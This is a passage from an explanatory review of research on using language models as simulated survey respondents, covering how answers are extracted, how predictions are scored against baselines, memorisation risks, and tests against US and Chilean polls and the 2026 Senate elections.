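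To find the vectors, the researchers collected the parties' positions from online voting guides. For each party, they trained a simple classifier to recognise its statements from the model's internal state, then picked the vectors that pointed most strongly along or against the direction the classifier learned. They kept a vector only if reversing its contribution made the party's name less likely. Finally, they ran a large set of personas through the model and averaged the weights on each party's vectors, counting each kind of persona in proportion to its share of real voters.

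They tried this with seven open models on elections in six countries. The internal estimates were often closer to election surveys than token probabilities were, especially in instruction-tuned models. The improvement was largest for demographic attributes such as age, education and employment in the United States and Britain. Results for political opinions varied by country. Giving the models the same party positions in the prompt often worked less well, so the added information doesn't fully explain the improvement.

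Ball and colleagues recommend the method for attributes where the model's output probabilities are spread over many categories. The regression behind this advice focused on cases where the internal estimates had already done better, so it is weak evidence about when they will do better. The main comparison was with token probabilities, which did worst in the tests by Meister and colleagues. A fairer comparison would be with the shares the same models state when asked. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

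### Option order, wording, language and model version

The order of the options affects people's survey answers, but it affected early language models far more. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 census questions without assigning personas and read the token probabilities. Every model showed a substantial bias linked to the letter "A", and small models often gave the same letter for nearly every question. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female population or a mostly male one.

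The standard remedy for order effects is to ask the question with the options in every order, or in many random orders, and average the results. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this, the base models' answers became almost evenly spread over the options, so they contained little information about the population. On average, the answers were no closer to the census figures than to an equal split. Among instruction-tuned models, only those with more than 70 billion parameters showed signs of doing better.

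The format of a persona also affects how well models predict responses. In the noodle experiment, Moon and colleagues gave the models the same facts either in prose or as a list of labels and values. The average correlation with human responses was 0.72 with prose and 0.80 with the list.

The effect of language is harder to isolate. Ball and colleagues wrote ten versions of their persona prompt in German, had them translated for the other countries and averaged the results over all ten. This reduces the influence of any single wording, but it doesn't show how much the language itself changes the results.

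Switching to a newer model can make predictions worse. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive releases in ten product lines, using an overall score for similarity to the human questionnaire data. The newest release scored lower than an earlier one by a statistically significant margin in five lines, and no line showed a significant improvement. A researcher who has validated one version therefore needs to test the next one before relying on it.

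### How much the analyst's choices matter

Each of these choices may be defensible, but together they give a researcher many ways to reach a different result. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological scales, one measuring belief that people get what they deserve and the other measuring gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. He tested 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, demographic detail, and whether the items were presented together or separately.

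The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 among the real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. One setup with GPT-3.5 gave 0.24 at a temperature of 1, but the same setup gave 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

Some of the apparent error comes from the small human sample. When Cummins split the 85 people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as the simulated correlations differed from the human one. But the simulated results still covered the full range from −0.40 to 0.78 among setups with a temperature of zero, where little randomness remains, so most of that spread must come from the analyst's choices.

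No setup was best on every measure. Those that ranked people more accurately on the just-world scale tended to be less accurate on the correlation between the scales. A researcher who tries several setups and reports the best can therefore make the method look good on almost any one measure.

Cummins also used 66 alternative setups to rerun the study in which Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 supply a missing interview answer. Depending on the setup, the correlation between the patterns of associations among answers in the simulated and human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend that researchers choose and report how they will extract answers before scoring any results.

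## Measuring how close a prediction comes

How good a prediction looks depends partly on how the researcher scores it. Suppose four people rate how likely they are to buy a product, from 1 to 7, and answer 2, 4, 5 and 7. The table shows scores for four invented sets of predictions of their answers.

| Measure | Drawn to the middle: 4, 4, 5, 5 | Wrong way round: 5, 5, 4, 4 | One point too low: 1, 3, 4, 6 | Always 4: 4, 4, 4, 4 |
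|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 50% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Individual accuracy | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Correlation across people | 0.83 | −0.83 | 1.00 | none |
| Error in the mean | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total variation distance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0 |

The predictions 4, 4, 5, 5 are exactly right for only half the people, and their standard deviation is about a quarter of the human one. The model missed both the person who hardly wanted the product and the person who was sure to buy it. The error in the mean is still zero, so the predictions would look perfect by that measure alone. Judged by their individual accuracy of 0.83, they would look nearly right for each person, and judged by their correlation, also 0.83, they would seem to rank people well.

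### Scoring predictions about individuals

Exact-match accuracy is the share of predictions identical to the person's answer. It suits answers with no order, such as the name of a political party. On a rating scale, it scores a prediction that is one point off the same as one that is several points off, and an exact match is harder to get when the scale has more points.

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three models some of a Taiwanese voter's survey answers and had them predict others. Google's Gemma 3 matched the real answer exactly least often (47.6 per cent of predictions) but came within one step of it most often (86.2 per cent).

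Individual accuracy gives partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ scale range)

Accuracy is 1 minus the ratio of the mean absolute deviation to the range. The mean absolute deviation is the average distance between prediction and answer, and the range is the highest possible answer minus the lowest. If four predictions are off by 2, 0, 0 and 2, the mean absolute deviation is 1. With a range of 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. On a yes/no question, this measure equals exact-match accuracy.

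These scores look high even for poor predictions. A model that always answers 4 on a seven-point scale cannot score below 0.5, since no answer is more than three points away. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared digital twins with their human counterparts in 19 new studies, where random answers had an average accuracy of 0.629.

Correlation across people measures whether the model gives higher predictions to the people who give higher answers. For one question, with human answers h, model predictions m, and means h̄ and m̄, it is

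r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) ÷ √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

where each sum runs over people. The result runs from −1 to 1. It stays the same if every prediction is too low by the same amount, which is why 1, 3, 4, 6 scores a perfect 1.00 without a single exact match. A company that wants to send samples to the keenest tenth of its customers could use those predictions. A company that wants to know how many people would answer 6 or 7 would be misled.

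If a model predicts the same answer for everybody, its correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0. To average correlations over many questions, they and others convert each correlation r with Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), average the z values, and convert the result back. With this method, the average of 0 and 0.8 is 0.5 instead of 0.4.

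Correlation can rise a lot while accuracy hardly changes. On a question about feeling a lack of control, Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.105 and an accuracy of 0.892 for personas with only demographics, compared with 0.555 and 0.907 for twins built from hundreds of earlier answers. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) similarly report that reasoning improved how well models ranked German survey respondents but left accuracy unchanged.

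When a model gives a probability instead of an answer, researchers can use the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 that a woman will call a price unfair scores 0.09 if she does and 0.49 if she doesn't.

### Scoring predictions about groups

The simplest group measure is the difference between the predicted and real means or percentages. To compare questions with different scales, researchers often divide the difference in means by the standard deviation of the human answers, which gives Glass's Δ. Errors in opposite directions cancel out when averaged, so the predicted mean can be exactly right even when every individual prediction is wrong.

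As in the shovel example, a matching distribution is little evidence that predictions are right for individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling the simulated answers among people leaves the distribution unchanged. In the table, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, 5, 4, 4 have identical scores on every group measure, though the second set ranks people backwards. Predictions can also get the order right and the mean wrong, as 1, 3, 4, 6 do, and a few real answers would be enough to reveal and correct the shift.

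Total variation distance compares the share of people who give each answer. If p is the human share for an option and q the predicted share, it is

TV = ½ Σ |p − q|

summed over the options. This is the share of answers that would have to move to another option, the error measure that Meister and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used. It ignores how far the answers have to move. If a fifth of people answer 1 and the model puts them all at 2, the distance is 0.2, and it is still 0.2 if the model puts them at 7.

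Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, takes this into account. On a scale with steps of one point, it is

W = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

where P(k) and Q(k) are the human and predicted shares of answers at k or below, and the sum runs over the scale points. The result is the average number of points by which answers would have to move. With a fifth of the answers misplaced, it is 0.2 if they land at 2 and 1.2 if they land at 7. It makes no sense for brands or parties, which have no order. For these, researchers use total variation or a related measure such as Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is also 0 for identical distributions.

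The ratio of standard deviations is the spread of the model's answers divided by the spread of the human ones. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's do (under-dispersion). A ratio of 1 doesn't show that the variation is real, since a model can also produce it by answering at random.

Under-dispersion can distort treatment effects too. Researchers often report these effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the real means differ by 1 point and the standard deviation is 2, d is 0.5. A simulation with the same 1-point difference but a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a d of 2, four times the real value.

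A model can track how people's average answer changes between situations and still predict the distribution of answers poorly, as the noodle experiment shows. Moon and colleagues asked people how many packs they would buy under each of twelve promotions. Of the ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro best tracked the changes in the human average, with a correlation of 0.77, and also predicted the distributions most accurately. Yet its distributions were on average 1.47 packs away from the human ones. Pooling all the human answers and predicting that one distribution for every promotion gave a distance of 0.64 packs.

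*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compares the correlations between questions in human answers with those in simulated answers, which none of these group measures does. Some models matched the survey well on average but had different correlations. The choice between measures also changed the study's conclusions.

A distance of 0.2 is hard to interpret if the reader has to decide whether to pay for a survey. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, convert error into a number of people. If θ is the true share of people who choose an option, a random sample of n people has an expected squared error of V/n, where

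V = Σ θ(1 − θ)

summed over the options. If G is the model's own squared error, also summed over the options, the model is worth

r = V ÷ G

respondents. Suppose people split 60 to 40 and the model predicts 70 to 30. Then V is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, G is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and the model is as accurate as an average random sample of 24 people.

A single prediction can be right by luck, so Bang and colleagues average V and G over many questions before dividing. The result doesn't guarantee that the prediction for any one question is close. On a set of 961 questions, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

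### Correlation across questions

Some studies instead correlate each person's answers to many questions with the model's predictions, then average the correlations over people. This usually gives a much higher number, because some questions get higher answers from nearly everyone.

Suppose Ann and Ben rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree that honesty matters, that taxes are too high and that littering is fine. Ann answers 7, 4, 2 and Ben answers 6, 5, 1. A model given no information about either of them predicts 7, 5, 1 for both. Across the three statements, its predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with Ann's answers and 0.99 with Ben's. But on each statement it predicts the same answer for both people, so its correlation across people is undefined.

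Real data show the same gap between correlations within a person and correlations across people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. For scores on five personality traits, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.83 across traits within a person and 0.56 across people within a trait. For choices in five economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger, the correlation was 0.48 across games within a person and 0.11 across people within a game. The researchers note that the 0.48 comes largely from predicting which games lead people to hand over more.

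The two correlations can rank methods differently. When Park and colleagues gave the model interviews and survey answers instead of demographics, its correlation across games fell from 0.56 to 0.45, but its correlation across people rose from 0.04 to 0.11.

Correlation across people measures how well a model predicts who is more likely to do something, such as buy a product or vote for a candidate. Correlation across questions measures how well it predicts which statements a person agrees with more, which could help an assistant choose among options for one user. But a high correlation across questions is evidence of knowledge about that user only if it is higher than the correlation obtained by using a typical person's answers as the prediction.

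### How consistent people are with themselves

Nobody answers a long questionnaire in exactly the same way twice. Test-retest consistency measures how closely people's second answers match their first, and normalised accuracy uses it as a yardstick:

normalised accuracy = the model's accuracy ÷ the person's own consistency

Toubia and colleagues had participants repeat 88 questions about two weeks after the earlier waves. Participants' two sets of answers agreed with an individual accuracy of 0.82. The digital twins scored 0.72 on the same measure, and dividing this by 0.82 gives a normalised accuracy of 0.88.

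It would be easy to read 0.88 as meaning that the twins had captured 88 per cent of what there was to know about each person. But random guesses scored 0.59 on the same questions, which is 0.72 after normalisation. The twins were a little over halfway from guessing to the participants' own consistency:

(0.717 − 0.592) ÷ (0.817 − 0.592) = 0.56

Park and colleagues had planned to report normalised accuracy, which divides the model's raw accuracy by people's consistency in their own answers. They now give those two figures side by side in their main results, which makes it easier to see how much of a normalised score comes from the model and how much from the division.

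A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. If a woman would answer "yes" to a question 80 per cent of the time and "no" the rest, her answers on two occasions match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. A model that always predicts "yes" is right 80 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18. The figure can exceed 1 because her second answer is as noisy as her first, while a good prediction leaves out the noise.

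The longer researchers wait before repeating their questions, the more people change their minds, which lowers their consistency and raises a model's normalised score. On 108 of 131 questions from the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues' participants were more consistent over two weeks than earlier respondents had been over the survey's two-year intervals.

Researchers correct correlations for inconsistency in a different way. Spearman's correction is

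corrected r = r ÷ √(people's consistency × the model's consistency)

where each consistency is the correlation between two rounds of answers. On the survey's ordered scales, the interview-based simulation had a correlation of 0.57 with people's answers. People's retest correlation was 0.76, and the model gave almost the same answers when run twice, so the corrected figure was 0.66. This estimates how well the model would do if people answered without noise, so it is not a measure of success at predicting the answers they actually give.

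For groups, the main source of noise is sampling. A poll of 1,000 people differs from the population it represents, so even a perfect forecast of the population would not match the poll exactly. Where Bang and colleagues knew the sample sizes, they subtracted the expected sampling error before judging the models.

### What a prediction has to beat

A prediction score is hard to interpret without a baseline. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues found that random guesses matched people's answers 35 per cent of the time. Predicting each question's most common answer for everyone in the sample raised this to 59.3 per cent, only 1.1 points below a model given each person's demographics. Comparing that model only with random guessing would make it seem much better at predicting how individuals differ than it was.

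The most common answer is a harder baseline to beat than another person's answer. If 70 per cent of people answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, predicting "yes" for everyone is right 70 per cent of the time, while a randomly chosen other person agrees with the respondent only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Finding the most common answer requires data on how people responded. When Park and colleagues took it from an earlier public survey instead of their own sample, the baseline was 56.3 per cent on the questions that both included.

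A prompt with no description of the person, called an empty persona, shows what the model predicts without personal details. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, an empty persona had an accuracy of 0.734, while twins given each person's full survey history had an accuracy of 0.748. Most of the twins' lead over random answers therefore came from the model's general knowledge, and very little came from the personal details.

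For a group, the baseline can be an equal split between the options or a real answer from somewhere else. In Bang and colleagues' units, an equal split was worth 4 respondents, the average real answer to other questions with the same options was worth 8, and another population's answer to the same question was worth 10. That last baseline beat all five open models they tested. An earlier poll is even harder to beat. For 44 questions that a US pollster repeated within five weeks, the earlier result was worth 286 respondents, compared with 18 to 86 for models with no real results in the prompt.

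Ordinary statistical models are the hardest baseline to beat when predicting individuals' answers. On the Taiwanese survey, Ku and colleagues compared language models with two programs trained on other respondents' answers. Predicting the majority answer was right 46.6 per cent of the time, a regression on demographics 47.0 per cent, and the best language model 52.1 per cent. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, reached 58.3 per cent when it could also use each respondent's other answers.

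*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a closer result for simulated samples. The best of 37 language models scored 0.81 for overall similarity to human questionnaire data. A copula, a statistical model that reproduces each question's distribution and the correlations between questions, scored 0.82, and the same people's real answers scored 0.89.

A trained baseline has an advantage because it learns from human answers to the question it predicts. Park and colleagues trained decision trees on about 840 people's answers per question and reached 72.6 per cent on the General Social Survey. With 200 people's answers, the trees reached 69.8 per cent, about the same as the interview-based simulation. The comparison's fairness depends on which answers the researcher already has. A researcher with 200 people's answers to a question could skip the interviews, but couldn't train the trees for a new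 question without first collecting answers to it.

### Memorised answers

A model can beat every baseline and still fail on new questions if it has memorised the published results. Unusually good performance on well-known material is one warning sign. Bang and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, but between 13 and 79 on six other survey programmes.

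Telling a model to ignore text it has read doesn't stop it from using that text. *Large Language Models* (2024), a study of how economists can use these models, tested whether a model could complete bills before the US Congress from the first half of their text. Even when the researchers told the model to ignore anything later than a set date, there was substantial evidence that it had seen the bills.

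The clearest test for memorisation uses questions that people answered after the model's training ended. Bang and colleagues collected 250 such questions from polls conducted in nine countries in October and early November 2026, and gave the models no access to web search. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents, compared with 6 to 23 on the older surveys, and their ranking hardly changed, which memorised results can't explain. The scores were probably higher because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better.

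Even if a poll was taken after the model's training data ends, the model may have seen earlier answers to the same question. Opinion often changes slowly, so a model that has learned last year's result can predict this year's without inferring anything. In the repeated US polls, the accuracy of predicting one wave from an earlier one shows how well a model could do this way.

Unpublished studies, such as the noodle experiment, are another option. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that Luke Hewitt and colleagues included unpublished experiments when they tested GPT-4's predictions of treatment effects. Such data stop being useful for this once they are public and later models train on them.

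Researchers can also write new versions of classic tasks. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that tests should use moral scenarios worded slightly differently from the familiar ones, because a model may respond to similar wording rather than to meaning. Peng and colleagues found an example of this with the default effect, people's tendency to keep whichever option is preselected. Their digital twins showed a strong effect in a well-known version of the experiment but not in a new one.

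*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) varied both the content of classic experiments and whether the prompt named them. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge the lengths of lines after the others in a group have all given the same wrong answer, and they go along with the group about a third of the time. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described a routine group task. When the prompt named the experiment, it conformed 83 per cent of the time with the original lines and 39 per cent with strings of invented symbols. Two Llama models hardly conformed in either case. The name may have led gpt-oss to draw on the published result, or it may have acted as an instruction to conform.

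Giving a task new content can change more than its familiarity. In anchoring experiments, an arbitrary number shown beforehand pulls people's estimates towards it. Bose found that gpt-oss ignored the number when estimating real quantities but relied on it almost completely for invented ones. Relying on the number is reasonable when no other information is available, so the difference is weak evidence of memorization. To interpret results from a new version, researchers need to test people on it as well.

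Answers can also leak through the prompt, because an interview may include almost the same question as the survey the model has to predict. Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and removed 27 survey questions that had a near-duplicate. Even then, interviewees had given the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions while talking about something else.

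## Predicting how a population divides on a survey question

A simulated poll only has to predict the share of people who choose each answer. It can be wrong about many individuals as long as the errors cancel out, so answer distributions look like the easiest of the four targets.

### An early benchmark

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first large tests in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from fifteen surveys by the Pew Research Center, on subjects from abortion to automation. They then compared the token probabilities of nine models with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. Their score is based on the Wasserstein distance W:

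alignment = 1 − W ÷ (N − 1)

where N is the number of answer options. If answers to a four-option question have to move 0.6 steps on average, alignment is 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.8. The researchers averaged this over all the questions.

When the models were given no persona, their answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' answers on climate change differ from Republicans'. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups whose opinions the models matched worst.

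The researchers then told the models which group to represent, for example by adding a short self-description to the prompt. Most models' answers moved closer to that group's. But the improvement was modest and about the same for every group, so the groups a model had matched worst before still lagged behind the others. Part of the mismatch may come from using token probabilities to measure the models' answers. Meister and colleagues later found that this method gave much worse distributions than asking a model what share of people would choose each answer.

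### Newer models against large US surveys

*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), Pew's September 2026 test of digital twins, reports that the twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Both faults would appear if the twins in each group gave that group's most typical answer too often. This would make an answer look nearly universal when it is typical of every group, and would push groups further apart when their typical answers differ.

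The draft paper *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) gives more detail on the size of such errors. It uses the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which asked 17,673 Americans whether they supported thirty policies, such as a border wall or a ban on assault rifles. Around thirty models, from small ones that run on a laptop to inexpensive commercial ones, answered as if they were these respondents.

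They scored individual answers by the proportionate reduction in error:

PRE = (E₁ − E₂) ÷ E₁

where E₁ is the number of errors made by always predicting the majority answer and E₂ is the number made by the model. Claude 3 Haiku did best. It matched 72.1 per cent of answers, with a PRE of 0.346. Together, these two figures imply that the majority baseline was right about 57 per cent of the time. If the researchers found that majority by pooling all thirty questions, a baseline that took the questions one by one would be harder to beat.

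The next table shows how far some of the models' predictions were from the real level of support, in percentage points. The first column gives the mean error over the thirty questions. The others give the median error for everybody and for each party's supporters.

| Model | Mean error, everybody | Median, everybody | Median, Democrats | Median, independents | Median, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
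| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.2 | 6.7 | 11.8 | 15.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.0 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 9.5 | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.2 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.2 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0 | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest mean error of any model, but it was off by 30 points on its worst question and predicted the wrong majority on five of the thirty questions.

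Bang and colleagues proposed a measure that converts a model's error into the number of randomly chosen respondents who would give an equally accurate estimate. Gemini's errors had a mean of 0.082 and a standard deviation of 0.072, so its average squared error was about 0.082² + 0.072², or 0.012. The expected squared error of an estimate from one random respondent is at most 0.25. Gemini was therefore no more accurate than a random sample of about 21 respondents (0.25 ÷ 0.012), in a study that interviewed more than 17,000.

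Later releases didn't do better in this test. GPT-5 mini was less accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Gemini 3 Flash was slightly less accurate than Gemini 2.0 Flash. But these are mostly cheap or small models, and none is among the strongest of late 2026. The stronger models that Bang and colleagues tested predicted polls from that autumn no more accurately than a sample of 49 respondents would. For a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, a sample of that size has a typical error of about 7 percentage points.

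### Errors that cancel out

In the table, every model's median error is smaller for all respondents together than for any one party. For Gemini 3 Flash, it is 6.7 points overall but 20 points for Democrats and 33 for Republicans. Party errors that large can produce such a small overall error only if they go in opposite directions and partly cancel.

Suppose a population is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 75 per cent of the Democrats and 35 per cent of the Republicans support a policy, so overall support is 55 per cent. A model that exaggerates the gap between the parties might predict 95 and 15 per cent. Its prediction of overall support would still be exactly right, but its prediction for each party would be off by 20 points.

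A client who wants only the national figure may not mind, but the prediction becomes inaccurate when the mix of people changes. In a state where 70 per cent are Republicans, real support is 47 per cent (0.3 × 75 + 0.7 × 35), while the model predicts 39 per cent. An accurate national percentage is therefore weak evidence that the same simulation will work for a state, an age group or a company's customers.

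Bisbee had found a similar problem earlier in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, which had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate their feelings towards social and political groups. FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages polls, says in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* that the model could sometimes reproduce broad averages, but its answers varied too little, and the relationships between people's characteristics and their answers often differed from the real ones. Shor and colleagues complain that later work has mostly cited Bisbee's study for its finding about averages.

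### Inference, memory or stereotype

A model could predict a group's answers by inferring them from what it knows about such people, recalling published results, or applying a stereotype. Shor and colleagues tried to distinguish these by using regressions to estimate how much each characteristic, such as party, race or age, contributed to people's real answers and to the simulated ones. Party had a much larger effect on the simulated answers than on the real ones, on every issue. They conclude that the models rely heavily on partisan stereotypes and use the other characteristics much less accurately.

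The regressions show that the models give party too much weight. They are weaker evidence about how the models make their predictions, because a careful forecaster would also start from party, and one who relied on it too heavily would produce the same pattern as a stereotype. The regressions also don't rule out memory. Shor and colleagues chose a survey from 2021 so that every model's training data would cover that year, which means the published results may have been in the data too. But recall can't have played a large part in the overall percentages, since a model that had memorised them would hardly miss by eight points or more.

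The draft also claims that accuracy falls for rare groups such as Black Republicans. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model with published figures, whether this is true depends on the measure. Its median error was 27.3 points for the 121 Black Republicans in the study and 28.8 points for White Republicans, so by this measure it had difficulty with Republicans in general. But it correctly predicted which side the majority took on only half of the questions for Black Republicans, compared with 83 per cent for White Republicans.

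Shor and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo's stability by giving it the same facts about 200 respondents in 100 different orders. Support for allowing abortion only after rape or incest or to save the mother's life ranged from 21 to 41 per cent, and ten-point ranges were common. But these ranges are between the extremes of 100 runs, and the standard deviation on most questions was about two points. If the model sampled its answers from its own probabilities, rerunning an identical prompt for 200 people could produce a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points, so the order of the facts may matter less than the ranges suggest.

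The models also rated their confidence in each answer, and these ratings helped somewhat to identify which answers were correct. GPT-4.1 nano got 70 per cent of all answers right, and 81 per cent right among the 43 per cent it was most confident about. This doesn't help a pollster much, because dropping the people whose answers are hard to predict would distort the sample.

### When nearly everybody agrees

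Much of this evidence comes from the United States, and the models' training data includes a great deal about American politics. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) tested models against a national survey in Chile, conducted through 1,482 face-to-face interviews in August and September 2024. Four models answered sixteen of the survey's questions as each respondent. One prompt gave only demographics, and the other added ideology and interest in politics. That makes 128 combinations of model, prompt and question, and 189,696 simulated respondents.

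González-Bustamante and colleagues report that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick each matched 94.0 per cent of people's answers about trust in political parties, which they call excellent performance.

The precision scores point to a duller explanation. These models almost certainly predicted that every persona would distrust the parties and Congress. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given answer that are correct, averaged here over the answers according to how common each is among real people. If 94 per cent of Chileans give one answer and a model predicts that answer for everyone, its precision for that answer is 0.94. That answer also makes up 0.94 of the average and the other answers add nothing, so the result is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.884. All three models scored 0.883, which is the same within rounding. For trust in Congress, the two GPT models matched 89.3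 per cent of answers with a precision of 0.797, which is also 0.893² after rounding.

That is a decent forecast of the population, missing by only six points on the parties. But it isn't evidence that the models can simulate Chileans, since anyone who knew the majority answer would get the same score. And if trust in parties doubled, the simulated figure could easily stay at zero.

The models did much worse when opinion was less lopsided. González-Bustamante and colleagues asked thirteen models to rate the country's economy on a five-point scale, and between 44 and 55 per cent of the models' answers matched people's own. Adding people's politics to the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's match rate from 53.0 to 55.3 per cent but lowered GPT-4o's from 49.2 to 43.9 per cent.

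The researchers also examined whether GPT-4o mini did better for some groups than for others. Nearly all the variation in its scores came from differences between questions, and hardly any from respondents' sex, age or whether they lived in a city. It predicted answers slightly better for people aged 45 to 59, but no other group stood out. The researchers did not test whether education or social class mattered. Part of the variation between questions comes from the score itself, which combines precision with the share of real answers the model recovers and so tends to be higher when most people agree.

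### Familiar questions and new ones

The best case for simulated polls comes from Verasight, a critic of the method. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulated ones fail. It has published more comparisons of the two than most, and they show where simulated polls come close to real results.

The first of them, Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, compared several models with a survey of 1,500 American adults. The average error ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model, and Verasight found that GPT-4o mini did better than the newer o3 and GPT-5. Errors were larger on questions that could not have been in the models' training data. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes further findings that even the best model overstated disapproval of Donald Trump and that the models almost never answered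 "don't know", whereas about 3 per cent of people did. For Black respondents, estimates of disapproval of Trump were off by as much as 15 points.

In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Verasight then tried to improve the method by having GPT-5 reason before answering and giving it each person's voting record and one of their attitudes. Accuracy did not reliably improve, and the model missed by 11.3 points on a question about immigration.

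*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, by Morris and Leff, compares a survey of 2,000 adults with a matching simulated sample, using questions submitted by outside researchers. Morris and Leff concluded that the simulation failed on both political and non-political questions. In the company's earlier results, which they also summarized, simulated samples came within 4 points on common political questions, but errors for demographic groups averaged about 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest groups.

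*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested the strongest simulation Verasight could build. The simulation came within 2.1 points of the real figure for approval of Trump and within 1.8 points on the generic ballot, which asks which party's candidate people would vote for in their district. Many pollsters would be content with errors of that size. On newer questions, the simulation was off by up to 12.8 points. Its error was 6.6 points overall but between 10.4 and 13.8 points within the parties, another sign that errors were cancelling out.

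Both successes came on questions where party affiliation nearly determines the answer. Suppose a sample is 46 per cent Democrats, 44 per cent Republicans and 10 per cent independents. If 95 per cent of the Democrats, 15 per cent of the Republicans and 60 per cent of the independents disapprove of a Republican president, about 56 per cent of the whole sample disapproves. Someone who knows the size of each group and roughly how its members answer can get close to that figure without a language model. The simulation takes the group sizes from real surveys.

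Approval ratings and voting intentions are also the questions that pollsters ask most often. A simulation that comes within two points of this month's approval rating is therefore impressive only if it is more accurate than last month's rating. In the repeated polls that Bang and colleagues studied, the earlier result was a better predictor than every model without access to real results. So the method works best where it is least needed, on questions that earlier polls have already asked, while people who commission a survey usually want to ask something new.

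Models can also mispredict opinion on familiar subjects. According to FiftyPlusOne, the February 2026 paper *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* compared several models' daily answers with good polls from the 2024 election campaign. Every model overestimated how favourably Americans saw Kamala Harris, often by a wide margin, although few subjects had received more coverage.

### The 2026 midterm elections

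Elections provide a test that doesn't rely on another survey being right. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) studied whether simulated voters could replace the respondents in pre-election polls for the US midterms of November 2026.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated polls with the results of fourteen Senate races. The root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties, which gives large misses extra weight, was 8.3 points for the simulated polls and 6.4 for averages of real polls taken on the same day.

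An error in a margin is twice the error in each party's share, because each vote wrongly given to one party is taken from the other. The simulated polls were therefore off by about 4.2 points on each party's share, and the polling averages by 3.2. In a close race, a random sample of about 145 voters would typically be off by 4.2 points, and a sample of about 244 by 3.2. Polling averages typically rest on far more interviews than that, so most of their error must come from other sources, such as who agrees to take part and who eventually votes.

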